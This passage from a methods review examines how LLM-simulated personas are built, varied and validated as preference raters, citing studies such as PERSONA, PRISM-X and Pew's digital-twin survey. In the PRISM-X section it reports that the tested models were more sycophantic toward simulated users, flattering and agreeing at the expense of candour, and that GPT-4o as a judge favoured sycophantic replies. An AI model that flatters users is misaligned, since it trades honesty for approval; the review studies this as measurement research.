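| Generalisability | Do the researchers discuss their limits and their own position? | They discuss the focus on the US, but not how their own backgrounds may have shaped the design |

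None of the 63 papers discussed the last point, so PERSONA is no worse than the rest in this respect. Its openness also lets outsiders find the instruction to write shorter answers.

The checklist would not have caught that instruction, because it covers the personas and not the labels attached to them. For preference data, a developer should also check how often a reward model can predict the label without seeing the profile. If it nearly always can, the profiles have almost no effect on the labels. The developer should then ask who confirmed the label, apart from the model that wrote the answers. PLURAL's survey respondents at least stated the values behind the preferred answers, although none of them read those answers.

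## Varying personas so that their effect can be measured

A dataset can contain thousands of detailed profiles that barely affect its labels. To find out whether a detail matters, a researcher has to change it and see whether the choice between two answers changes too. The result is hard to interpret if other things change at the same time. A prompt about a 34-year-old nurse and one about a 60-year-old farmer differ in age and occupation, and often in length and phrasing, and any of these could explain a different choice.

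### Changing one attribute

A profile swap changes one attribute and keeps every other word the same. If a simulated rater picks answer A when described as a 34-year-old nurse and answer B when described as a 60-year-old nurse, the change must come from the stated age or from chance.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire as 100 real Lithuanian employees. The researchers then switched each profile's role, education or gender and ran the questionnaire again. The table gives the average changes in the models' answers, measured in standard deviations of the human answers.

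| Attribute swapped | Shift in the models' answers | Difference between the human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44, but only 15 people had secondary education |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | Not significant |

Models can answer differently when they receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers also ran 30 unchanged profiles 20 times. They estimated from these runs that noise alone would produce a score of about 0.09 on one of their measures, which divides the average shift by how much the shift varies between respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.40 on the gender swap, the highest of any model, yet its answers had moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations. A small shift can score highly if it is consistent across many respondents, so researchers should also report the size of the shift.

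For preference pairs, the baseline is how often a simulated rater's choice flips when the same prompt is rerun. If 8% of choices flip on a rerun and 10% flip after swapping a persona attribute, the attribute has had little effect.

### Crossing attributes in a grid

Swapping one attribute measures its effect only alongside the persona's other attributes, so a swap might show that age matters for a nurse but miss that it doesn't for a farmer. A full grid covers every combination of the chosen attributes. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) combines two ages, two genders and two nationalities (US-born or immigrant) into eight versions of each request for advice.

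Suppose a developer wants to test two genders, three ages and two countries. That makes 12 profiles, and writing each in three ways makes 36 variants. With 50 prompts, and with each pair of answers shown in both orders because models can favour a position, the grid requires

$$2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 50 \times 2 = 3{,}600$$

judgements. Only comparisons that match on everything else isolate an attribute.

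| Question | What to compare | Matched comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Does gender matter? | A man and a woman | 1,800 |
| Does country matter? | The two countries | 1,800 |
| Does age matter? | Two of the three ages | 1,200 for each pair of ages |
| Does wording matter? | Two wordings of one profile | 1,200 for each pair of wordings |
| Does the gender gap depend on country? | The gap in one country and the gap in the other | 900 |

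All 3,600 judgements come from the same 50 prompts. If gender matters for questions about childcare but not for questions about tax, the result depends heavily on how many of the 50 prompts are about childcare, and adding variants doesn't change that.

A smaller design can therefore be as good or better. The developer could draw one wording and one answer order at random for each prompt, then use them for all 12 profiles. This takes 600 judgements, a sixth of the original number, and still gives 300 matched comparisons of men and women. With all 3,600 judgements, the developer could cover 300 prompts instead of 50. However, this design is a weaker test of wording, because each prompt appears in only one wording.

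Long profiles rule out a full grid. Even if each of PERSONA's 33 attributes had only two possible values, there would be about 8.6 billion combinations. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave each of their ten personas a single attribute because crossing just three attributes across all their models and tasks would have taken too much computing.

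Political scientists handle long lists with conjoint experiments, which draw a random value for every attribute at once. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) applies the method to simulated participants. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that someone chooses a profile when one attribute changes, taken over the combinations of all the others. In a conjoint experiment the profiles are the options, whereas here they describe the judge, but the same calculation works:

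$$\text{effect of gender} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(A \mid \text{woman}, z) - P(A \mid \text{man}, z)\big]$$

where $z$ stands for the other attributes. The result depends on how common each $z$ is. Suppose women choose A 10 points more often than men in one country and 10 points less often in the other. With equal numbers of profiles from each country, the estimated effect is zero. With 80% from the first country, it is 6 points.

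A grid gives every combination of attributes the same weight, including combinations that are rare in life. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a full grid of freelancer profiles and acknowledges this. Breaking the natural links between attributes lets the researchers isolate each one, and they don't aim for a representative sample. To estimate an attribute's effect in an actual population, they would have to reweight the results.

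### Pairing prompts and personas at random

Castricato and colleagues also broke the natural link between topics and groups by pairing PERSONA's prompts and personas at random. This keeps a model from learning that link, and it makes comparisons between large groups fair, because old and young personas, for example, judge the same mix of topics on average.

Individual personas aren't directly comparable, because each received 150 of the 3,000 training prompts and any two share only seven or eight on average. A retired manager's choices may differ from a young teacher's because they judged different prompts. A profile swap avoids this problem by giving both personas the same prompts.

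The loss of realism can also distort the size of an effect. Suppose a profile changes 20% of choices about pensions and 2% of choices about everything else. If 5% of the prompts in a dataset are about pensions, the profile changes 2.9% of choices. If 30% of the prompts retired people write are about pensions, it changes 7.4% of the choices for those prompts. Researchers can correct for this by reporting effects by topic and weighting each topic by how often each group raises it, using frequencies estimated from a dataset such as PRISM.

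### Adding an attribute and measuring agreement

Researchers can also add an attribute to a profile and measure how much the persona's choices change. For each attribute in PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues built 40 personas from three other attributes, then made a copy of each with the tested attribute added. They compared the two versions' choices on 20 questions.

Two simulated raters who choose between two answers will often agree by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

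$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two versions agree on 80% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is $(0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.6$. A kappa of 1 means the added attribute changed no choices, and lower values mean it had more influence. On 20 questions, 80% agreement is 16 matching choices, and one more changed choice would lower kappa to 0.5. The measure is therefore coarse for a single persona, which is one reason to use 40 personas.

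Castricato and colleagues conclude that the persona as a whole affects the choices but that no single attribute "overpowers the persona". That is plausible, but the test has weaknesses. Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer nearly always wins. If each version of a persona picks that answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of −0.11. If choices in this test were as one-sided as GPT-4's 96% preference for revised answers in the main dataset, the kappas are weak evidence about the attributes' effects. The researchers also revised the answers to suit each persona, so if the two versions received separate revisions, the test changed the answers along with the attribute.

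An average over 20 questions can also hide an attribute that determines the answer to only one of them. Religion, for example, might settle a question about prayer and have no effect on the other 19. The paper also reports that when models summarised the parts of a persona that mattered for a given question, they dropped age and lifestyle most often, which suggests that relevance does vary.

The result may not carry over to full profiles either. Adding "Democrat" to a persona with three unrelated attributes gives the model new information, but adding it to a full profile that already includes "liberal" gives it very little. Removing either label alone from the full profile might have almost no effect, even if removing both would change many choices.

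Adding or removing text also changes a prompt's length and layout, which swapping text largely avoids. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated clients considered two revisions of an engagement letter, a contract for professional services. Their acceptance rate was 17.25 points higher for one revision when the prompt included persona descriptions, but 15.50 points higher for the other when it didn't. The researchers also assembled the prompt differently when they left out the personas, and they warn that the missing personas may not be the only cause of the reversal.

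### How much detail to include

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, varied the amount of detail while keeping the people the same. Yao described 20 people at four nested levels:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | One sentence giving an occupation |
| Basic | Adds name, age, race, gender and location |
| Mid | Adds education, income, marital status, religion and politics, for about 60 words in total |
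| Pro | Adds a life story of about 150 words |

Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions at each level and with no persona. Another model split the answers into separate opinions, and Yao measured the average distance in meaning between them.

One sentence about an occupation produced most of the gain in variety on most models. Its effect was about 2.5 times that of the best simple alternative. These alternatives included more random sampling and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Moving from Role to Basic didn't consistently increase variety, and reduced it on three models. Mid added almost nothing, while Pro increased variety modestly on all seven models.

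Adding personas helped more than making them longer. When Yao split the 20 personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. Random halves of the answers generated without personas differed by only about 30%.

The Basic level changes five things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them narrowed the opinions. Yao suggests that extra demographic details may trigger stereotypes. To test that, a researcher could add race, age and the other details to the Role description one at a time. More varied opinions also aren't necessarily more accurate, since a model could produce many distinct opinions that few people hold.

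Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used nested profiles to measure accuracy, and their results were just as uneven. On a scale where 1 means a model's answers match the statistical patterns in the human data, profiles with gender and age averaged 0.67. Adding role and education, the strongest predictors of the human answers, lowered the average to 0.61. The full profile raised it to 0.70. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which compares simulated and real feedback on designs, also finds no systematic benefit from more detailed personas.

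### The same facts in a different order

Two prompts with the same facts can produce different results. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions as each of 200 real respondents from a US political survey. They repeated this 100 times, each time listing the demographic and ideological facts in a new random order.

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates of support across runs ranged from 5.9 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the policy. It was at least 10 points for 13 of the 30 policies. On one abortion question, estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

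The extremes of 100 runs exaggerate the typical variation, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4.0 points. Some of that variation may be ordinary randomness, which could be measured by running one fixed order 100 times, but the published table doesn't include this comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and newer ones may vary less. Even so, a researcher who describes men in one order and women in another could easily mistake an effect of order for a gender difference.

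Keeping the order fixed prevents that mistake but ties the result to one order. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives 31 attributes in a fixed order, with personal values last, and acknowledges that this order may have influenced its results. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses ten hand-written templates that vary both wording and sentence order, so that no single order determines the average.

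Shor and colleagues also conclude that models simulate uncommon groups worst, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are mixed. The model correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took on only 50% of the issues, compared with 83% for White Republicans. But its average error in the level of support was slightly smaller for Black Republicans, at 26.9 points compared with 29.0. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so their true opinions are uncertain. In an experiment, a grid can give an unlikely combination of traits as many judgements as a common one without making the simulation of it any more accurate.

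### Labels, names and dialect

A researcher has to choose a persona format and decide whether to state an attribute or hint at it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes a name and title ("Ms. Hernandez"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") and a category label ("a person of gender 'female'"). It suggests that explicit descriptions may trigger more stereotypes because training text links such descriptions more directly to claims about groups.

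In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue across 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights. The cues were explicit labels, first names, African American dialect, and earlier conversations by real Black or White users. None of the questions had a correct answer that depended on race or gender.

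The kind of cue affected the models' answers more than the user's group did. When the researchers used one cue for both groups, the models' answers changed in almost the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of about 0.98). When they used different cues for one group, the correlation fell to about 0.66. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. A study with only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and almost a quarter for gender.

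One reason is that hints often fail to convey the attribute. When asked to identify the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of Black users from explicit labels, but only 9.7% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. Hints also carry other information. Dialect lowered the prompts' reading level, while earlier conversations raised it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo-2, a small open model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in any other model's. Those gaps must come at least partly from the language itself.

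Weeber and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven models and a different set of tasks. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in nine with real conversation histories, and in one when the system prompt contained a name. The average results under different cues were still highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. Such correlations can be high just because some questions get a "yes" no matter who asks, so they don't show that the cues produce the same gaps between groups.

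The best cue depends on what the developer wants to test. If a product inserts "the user is a nurse" into its system prompt, that label is the realistic cue. If users reveal their background gradually, a test with labels will probably overstate the effect. Labels are easier to control than names, which also suggest class and age, or dialect, which changes the request itself.

### Telling an attribute from its wording

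Crossing attributes with wordings makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a developer measures how much more often simulated women choose answer A than simulated men, in percentage points, and gets one of these results:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Unstable gap | 19 | 1 | −2 | 6 |

The averages are identical, but only the stable gap is good evidence of a gender effect. An unstable gap suggests that something in the first wording caused it, perhaps "mother" where the others have "woman with two children". The developer should compare the prompts' length, reading level and associations before drawing a conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues recommend this kind of audit and advise reporting each cue's result separately. A wording that makes men and women equally likely to choose A is harmless if both groups receive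 it.

Even when a swap changes only one attribute and leaves the rest of the text fixed, a model may infer other traits from that attribute. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a persona's attitude to risk and found that the persona's choice of phone case shifted between bright orange and muted grey.

They then tried to prevent such shifts in five open models across 477 test scenarios. Stating a definite preference for the unrelated trait, such as muted colours, left noticeable shifts in at most 3.6% of scenarios. Stating that the person had no preference left noticeable shifts in 38% to 76%, depending on the model. A developer can't simply assign everyone a favourite colour, because that changes the person and sometimes weakens the effect under study.

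These side effects can distort the main result. In a simulated choice between two investment funds, giving the simulated person a taste for risk raised the share choosing the riskier fund by 95.0 percentage points when that fund's brochure had a vivid colour label. The increase was 69.5 points when the labels were swapped, even though the prompt stated that the colours were random and that the person had no colour preference. The difference came from three of the five models, while the other two showed little or none.

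Writing style could obscure a persona's effect on which answer is preferred. If the answer that recommends a risky career move is also the livelier one, a risk-loving persona may pick it for its advice or for its style. The developer can write each recommendation in both a lively and a plain style, then check whether the persona still prefers the risky advice when the cautious advice is livelier.

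## Testing simulated raters against real people

Swapping profiles can show that a simulated rater responds to a stated age or occupation, but researchers have to ask real people of that age or occupation to learn whether they would choose the same way. In studies that have done so, how closely simulated raters appear to match real people varies considerably depending on whether the comparison is between whole populations, groups or individuals.

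### People who imitate a persona

Castricato and colleagues tested PERSONA's simulated raters against 80 people recruited on Prolific. Each participant was told to imitate an assigned persona, rather than being matched to one they resembled. Four participants played each of 20 personas and judged answers to ten questions. The researchers took the majority choice among three of the four, keeping the fourth as a spare, and compared it with the choices of GPT-4 and three other models playing the same personas.

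GPT-4's kappa with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa in that range means GPT-4 and the participant made the same choice on eight or nine questions out of ten. The paper is inconsistent about how the models compare, since it singles out GPT-4 for its high agreement and then places Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large above it.

The result shows that GPT-4 and the participants had a similar idea of each persona, but it can't show that the idea is right. GPT-4's agreement with its own labels has the same limitation. A 25-year-old student imitating the retired manager from the Philippines relies on general ideas about older Filipino women, and GPT-4 learned from text full of the same ideas. The majority vote makes a shared mistake more likely because it keeps only the most conventional reading of a persona.

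The check is still useful, because a low kappa would have suggested that GPT-4 was misreading the profiles. It may be enough for a developer who only wants labels that fit a written description, for example to train a model to follow an assistant persona. But finding out what retired managers prefer requires asking some of them. Hardly anyone would match all 33 attributes of a PERSONA profile, so it is easier to start with real people, describe them to a model and see whether it can predict their choices.

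### The simulated half of PRISM-X

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared simulated raters with real people. Their 530 returning participants talked to four models side by side and then ranked them. Each participant did this four times: once on any topic, once on something important to them, once on something controversial and once on their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics, their description of their own values and their statement of how an AI model should behave. Excluding trials with technical errors left 1,855 pairs of human and simulated rankings to compare.

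The simulation had two main versions. In the transcript version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the conversation version, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them. The transcript version is easier, partly because a person's messages may reveal which model they liked.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four models make six pairs, so

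$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}$$

Suppose a participant ranks the models W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the simulated participant ranks them X, W, Z, Y. Both put W and X above Y and Z, so they agree on the order of four of the six pairs. They disagree on the other two pairs, W with X and Y with Z, so tau is $(4-2)/6$, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

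The researchers used the participants' own consistency as the standard for a good score. Each participant had ranked the conversations directly and also rated each one from 0 to 100, so the researchers converted the ratings into a second ranking and compared the two.

| | Transcript version | Conversation version | Participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
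| Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties | 61% | 55.5% | 78.5% |
| Same favourite model (25% by chance) | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The second row gives the share of pairs in the same order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$, and is the most relevant row for preference data. If a developer turned the conversation version's rankings into preference pairs, about 44% of the labels would contradict the person they were supposed to represent, compared with 50% for random labels.

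Even the participants contradicted themselves on about a fifth of pairs, so no simulation could be expected to reach a tau of 1. They gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, however. A second ranking some weeks later would probably agree less with the first, so 0.57 probably overstates how stable people's preferences are.

The paper's estimates imply that the most popular model came first in about a third of the human rankings, so a developer who named that model as everyone's favourite would have matched about as many people as the conversation version did. The transcript version did better, so GPT-4o could extract some information about individuals from their real conversations.

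### Why the overall ranking still came out right

The same simulations closely reproduced the overall result. The researchers used an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings to score each model, once from all the human rankings and once from all the simulated ones. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 for the transcript version and 0.98 for the conversation version. This was not a difficult test, because there were only four models and people clearly preferred two of them. Even so, the transcript version put the top two in the wrong order.

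Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a simulated panel assigns A to a random 60% of them. The panel has the overall share exactly right, but it matches an individual's choice only

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of the time. A panel that chooses A for everyone would match 60% of individuals, yet it would report a unanimous preference where four people in ten disagree. Neither panel knows anything about any particular person.

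A developer who tunes a prompt to match more individuals' answers may therefore make the overall distribution of simulated answers less accurate. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found cases of this among 340 respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. The study covers only two questions, three models and six prompts, but the arithmetic is a reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. The paper recommends validating individual agreement and the overall distribution separately.

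Aggregate results can also hide position bias. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the four models, so each position should have held the favourite 25% of the time. For human participants, the shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%. In the transcript version, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 33.8% of the time and the model in the last position best 15.0%. In the conversation version, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

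This bias barely affected the overall ranking because every model appeared in every position about equally often. But it must have affected many individual rankings, which then reflected the arbitrary order of the models instead of what GPT-4o could infer about the person. If a developer always listed the new model first, the overall ranking would be wrong too.

### Simulated users have different conversations

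When GPT-4o chose its own topics, it tended to pick familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. The participants also talked about abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration to the UK, which GPT-4o hardly ever raised. Some participants discussed events from after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated users resembled one another far more than the participants did, and the difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

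Topics alone don't explain the poor match with individuals. In another version, GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message, and the results were similar to those of the conversation version.

GPT-4o also played a very agreeable kind of user. GPT-5.4 scored the messages from both sides on scales from 1 to 10.

| What the user's messages showed | Participants | GPT-4o playing them |
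|---|---|---|
| Flattery and ready agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the model as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The tested models' replies were 1.25 points more opinionated and 0.85 points more specific with simulated users than with real ones. They were also 0.41 points more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user at the expense of candour. Ratings of a model's replies to simulated users therefore partly measure behaviour that real users would not have seen.

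The difference also changed how conversations developed. When a real participant became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did so, the model tended to flatter less. A developer using simulated conversations to check whether a model slides into mutual flattery could therefore wrongly conclude that it corrects itself.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, shared some of the participants' preferences. Both favoured sycophantic replies to a similar degree, as well as longer ones, with each extra 100 characters raising the odds of first place by about 15%. Replacing people with simulated raters would not remove these biases from preference data.

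### Groups and the survey average

A developer may not need simulated raters to predict individuals' answers. If the raters matched the answers of groups such as women, pensioners or people without degrees, a panel of them could still show how well a model serves each group. Most of the evidence on whether they match comes from surveys, where researchers can compare simulated answers with those of large samples of real people.

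*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, September 2026) compared high-quality opinion polls with synthetic surveys of digital twins, which are simulated copies of particular respondents. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

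The survey company Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that estimates from a system called THESEUS missed by 6.6 percentage points for the public as a whole, but by 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Increasing the panel from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since a larger panel repeats the same mistakes. Verasight has a commercial interest in human respondents, but Pew also found that estimates were less accurate for groups than for the public as a whole.

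A developer who knows the overall result can always assume that every group answers like the average, so whether errors of 10 points are acceptable depends on how far off that assumption would be. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used this assumption as the baseline. The study gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada. The surveys covered seven topics, including health, crime and values, and the study defined groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

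The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey average would have been. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models also rarely matched the survey on which groups differed most.

This is a worse result than it may seem, because a model doesn't have to be very good to beat the average. Suppose a group's support for some policy is 10 points above the overall level. Assuming the average gives an error of 10 points. A model that has the overall level right but shrinks the difference to 2 points has an error of only 8, and one that exaggerates it to 18 also has an error of 8. In general, if the true difference is $d$ and the model multiplies it by $k$, then

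$$\text{model's error} = |k-1| \times |d|, \qquad \text{error of the average} = |d|$$

If the model does worse, it must either more than double the difference ($k$ above 2), reverse it ($k$ below 0), or have the overall level wrong, which adds an error to every group's estimate.

A developer can reduce this last error by telling the model the overall result. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested this and measured accuracy as the number of real respondents needed to match it. For 339 answers by party groups, assuming that each party matched the overall result was as accurate as surveying 11 of its members. For 20 demographic and political groups in the GSS, it was as accurate as surveying 36 members of each group. For percentages near 50%, the standard error of a sample of $n$ people is about $50/\sqrt{n}$ points, so the typical errors were about 15 and 8 points. The overall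 result is a poorer guide to parties because members of different parties disagree more.

When shown the overall result, the three smallest open models were worth only 3 to 9 party members, so simply repeating that result would have been more accurate. Mistral-Small-24B was worth 14 and Qwen3.8-27B 20, so larger models can add some information about groups when they are given the overall result. The paper also found that GPT and Claude models did much better when one prompt asked about both the group and the whole population, because the errors in the two estimates then tended to match. Some of the models' success on the GSS may come from memorization, since its results were published before the models were trained.

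### How differences both shrink and grow

Pew's twins exaggerated group differences, while Verasight reports that THESEUS pulled every group towards an even split. Ratto found both faults, depending on the topic. A model could produce both if it estimated each group's preferences correctly but then gave every member of the group the more likely answer.

| | Real share choosing A | Simulated share choosing A | Real gap | Simulated gap |
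|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups lean opposite ways | 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | 20 points | 100 points |
| Groups lean the same way | 90% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 30 points | 0 points |

The smaller real gap becomes enormous and the larger one vanishes. In both cases, disagreement within the groups disappears, which would also explain why some answers looked nearly universal in Pew's study. Sampling more randomly could restore some of this disagreement, but only if the model's underlying estimates are accurate.

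A model that hedges makes the opposite mistake. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy and the model estimates 78% and 22%, it is off by 12 points for each party, but its overall estimate of 50% is still correct if the parties are the same size. This would be consistent with THESEUS doing better on the public as a whole than on any party.

The type of question matters too, although the studies disagree about how. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which examined what models gain from a respondent's demographic record, found that they preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes. The distortion of attitudes was strongest for religious and ethnic groups. Ratto found that on some questions the models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience while widening differences by education, sex and race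 or ethnicity. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A developer therefore can't correct the results by widening or narrowing every gap by a standard amount.

A model trained on preference data that exaggerates group differences could learn to answer men and women differently when most of them want the same thing. If the data understates those differences, it would hide a group that the model serves badly.

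### What improves a simulated rater

Some of the weakest results come from old models. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 in a 2024 paper, and Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a 2026 paper. Kirk and colleagues call their method relatively naive and point to simulators trained for the purpose. HumanLM (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to match a model's description of a user's state of mind to the user's real behaviour. A 2025 method uses reinforcement learning over several turns to keep a simulated person in character.

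Newer general-purpose models have not solved the problem by themselves. Pew's and Ratto's studies, both from late 2026, still found it. Verasight found that using newer models, combining models and adding live news didn't help, and sometimes made the answers worse. Giving a model more information about the person it simulates has produced clearer gains.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) discusses an experiment that added people's survey answers and interviews to the model's prompt. The model's accuracy on General Social Survey questions whose answers it had not seen rose from 60.4% to 72.8%. People who took the survey again repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so the added information closed about 65% of the gap between the model's original accuracy and people's own consistency.

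Researchers often report such results as relative accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two earlier sets of digital twins that scored 85% and 88% on this measure. The first used interviews with over 1,000 people, and the second, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. Twin-2K-500's actual accuracy was 72%, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their answers. At that rate, random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 61% in relative accuracy, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds.

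The Twin-2K-500 twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the researchers tested. This matters for profile swaps because a simulated person can answer most questions correctly and still react incorrectly to changes.

Personal histories help less with groups than with individuals. *Necessary for What?* found that estimates for populations and groups gained little from each respondent's demographic record. For open models, most of that gain remained when researchers replaced the record with census data or an invented persona. Past choices are therefore most valuable to a developer who wants to predict individuals, but a developer with only demographic profiles lacks them.

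#### Correcting the simulation with real answers

Another approach is to use a small human sample to correct the overall result of biased simulated answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues used two panel surveys on nutrition, politics and economics to study how to divide a limited number of human answers between improving the simulation and correcting its results.

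The simplest correction measures the error on people whose real choices are known and subtracts it:

$$\text{corrected share} = S_{\text{panel}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - S_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose 70% of a large simulated panel prefer the shorter answer. In a sample of 400 real people, 61% prefer it, but the model chooses it 72% of the time when simulating those same people. The simulation is 11 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the panel is 59%.

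The correction works well only if the model also predicts individuals reasonably accurately. If the simulated and real choices differ for 44% of the sample, as they did in PRISM-X's conversation version, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with about 2.4 points for the 400 human answers alone. The developer would then do better to ignore the simulation. In this example, the simple correction reduces the standard error only when fewer than about 25% of the choices differ. More refined corrections can give a poor simulation less weight.

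A developer can use the method to correct an estimated total, such as how many people prefer short answers, but it doesn't correct the individual labels in the simulated panel's preference pairs.

#### Letting the model abstain

A developer can also keep only the judgements in which the simulated rater is confident. Suppose the rater is right 61% of the time overall, but 85% of the time on the 30% of pairs where it reports high confidence. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs is then about 51%, which is close to chance, so the developer loses almost nothing by discarding those judgements and can ask people about the pairs instead. Ding and colleagues' method for choosing whom to ask follows the same logic.

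The main risk is that the model is more confident about some people's choices than others'. Suppose 80% of a panel has typical opinions for their group and 20% has unusual ones. If the model is confident about half of the choices made by people with typical opinions and a tenth of those made by people with unusual opinions, and abstains otherwise, the people with unusual opinions will supply less than 5% of the remaining judgements. Abstaining then makes the labels more accurate but the panel less representative, so the developer has to check whose judgements were discarded.

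### An acceptance test

A developer can decide whether to use a simulated panel by comparing it with a moderate number of real people. The design below assumes that 75% of the intended users belong to group A and 25% to group B.

The developer recruits 200 people from each group, rather than 300 and 100, so that the smaller group gets an adequate test. Each person judges ten pairs of answers from a set of 100 pairs, which gives every pair about 20 judgements per group. The prompts should be new, because a model may have been trained on published results. The judgements must come from people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that if synthetic answers circulate as human survey data, they will contaminate the human benchmarks that could reveal errors in synthetic answers.

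A week or two later, the participants judge some of the same pairs again. The share of choices they repeat is the self-consistency ceiling. The model plays each participant without seeing their choices and judges every pair in both orders. The developer also varies the order of facts in the profile. That order alone can shift the results, as Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also found.

For the population-average baseline, the developer predicts that each person will choose whatever most of the other participants chose, weighting the groups by their real size. The simulated rater's score is the share of the possible improvement over this baseline that it achieves:

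$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{simulated accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{\text{self-consistency} - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

The test might produce these results:

| | Simulated rater | Population-average baseline | Self-consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, weighted 75:25 | 69.5% | 63.5% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Group A | 76% | 66% | 80% | 0.71 |
| Group B | 50% | 56% | 80% | −0.25 |

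The simulated rater predicts group A well but predicts group B worse than the baseline does. Its judgements would therefore make the training data less accurate for a quarter of users, even though its overall score suggests that it is useful. With 2,000 judgements per group, B's six-point shortfall is probably not due to chance. But judgements of the same pair or by the same person tend to be similar, and the developer should allow for this when calculating the margin of error.

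A stricter baseline would also use the participants' demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with several simpler predictors fitted to human data, on both the GSS and the World Values Survey. A developer who already has human judgements can fit such a predictor cheaply, so there is little reason to pay for the simulation if the predictor does as well as the language model.

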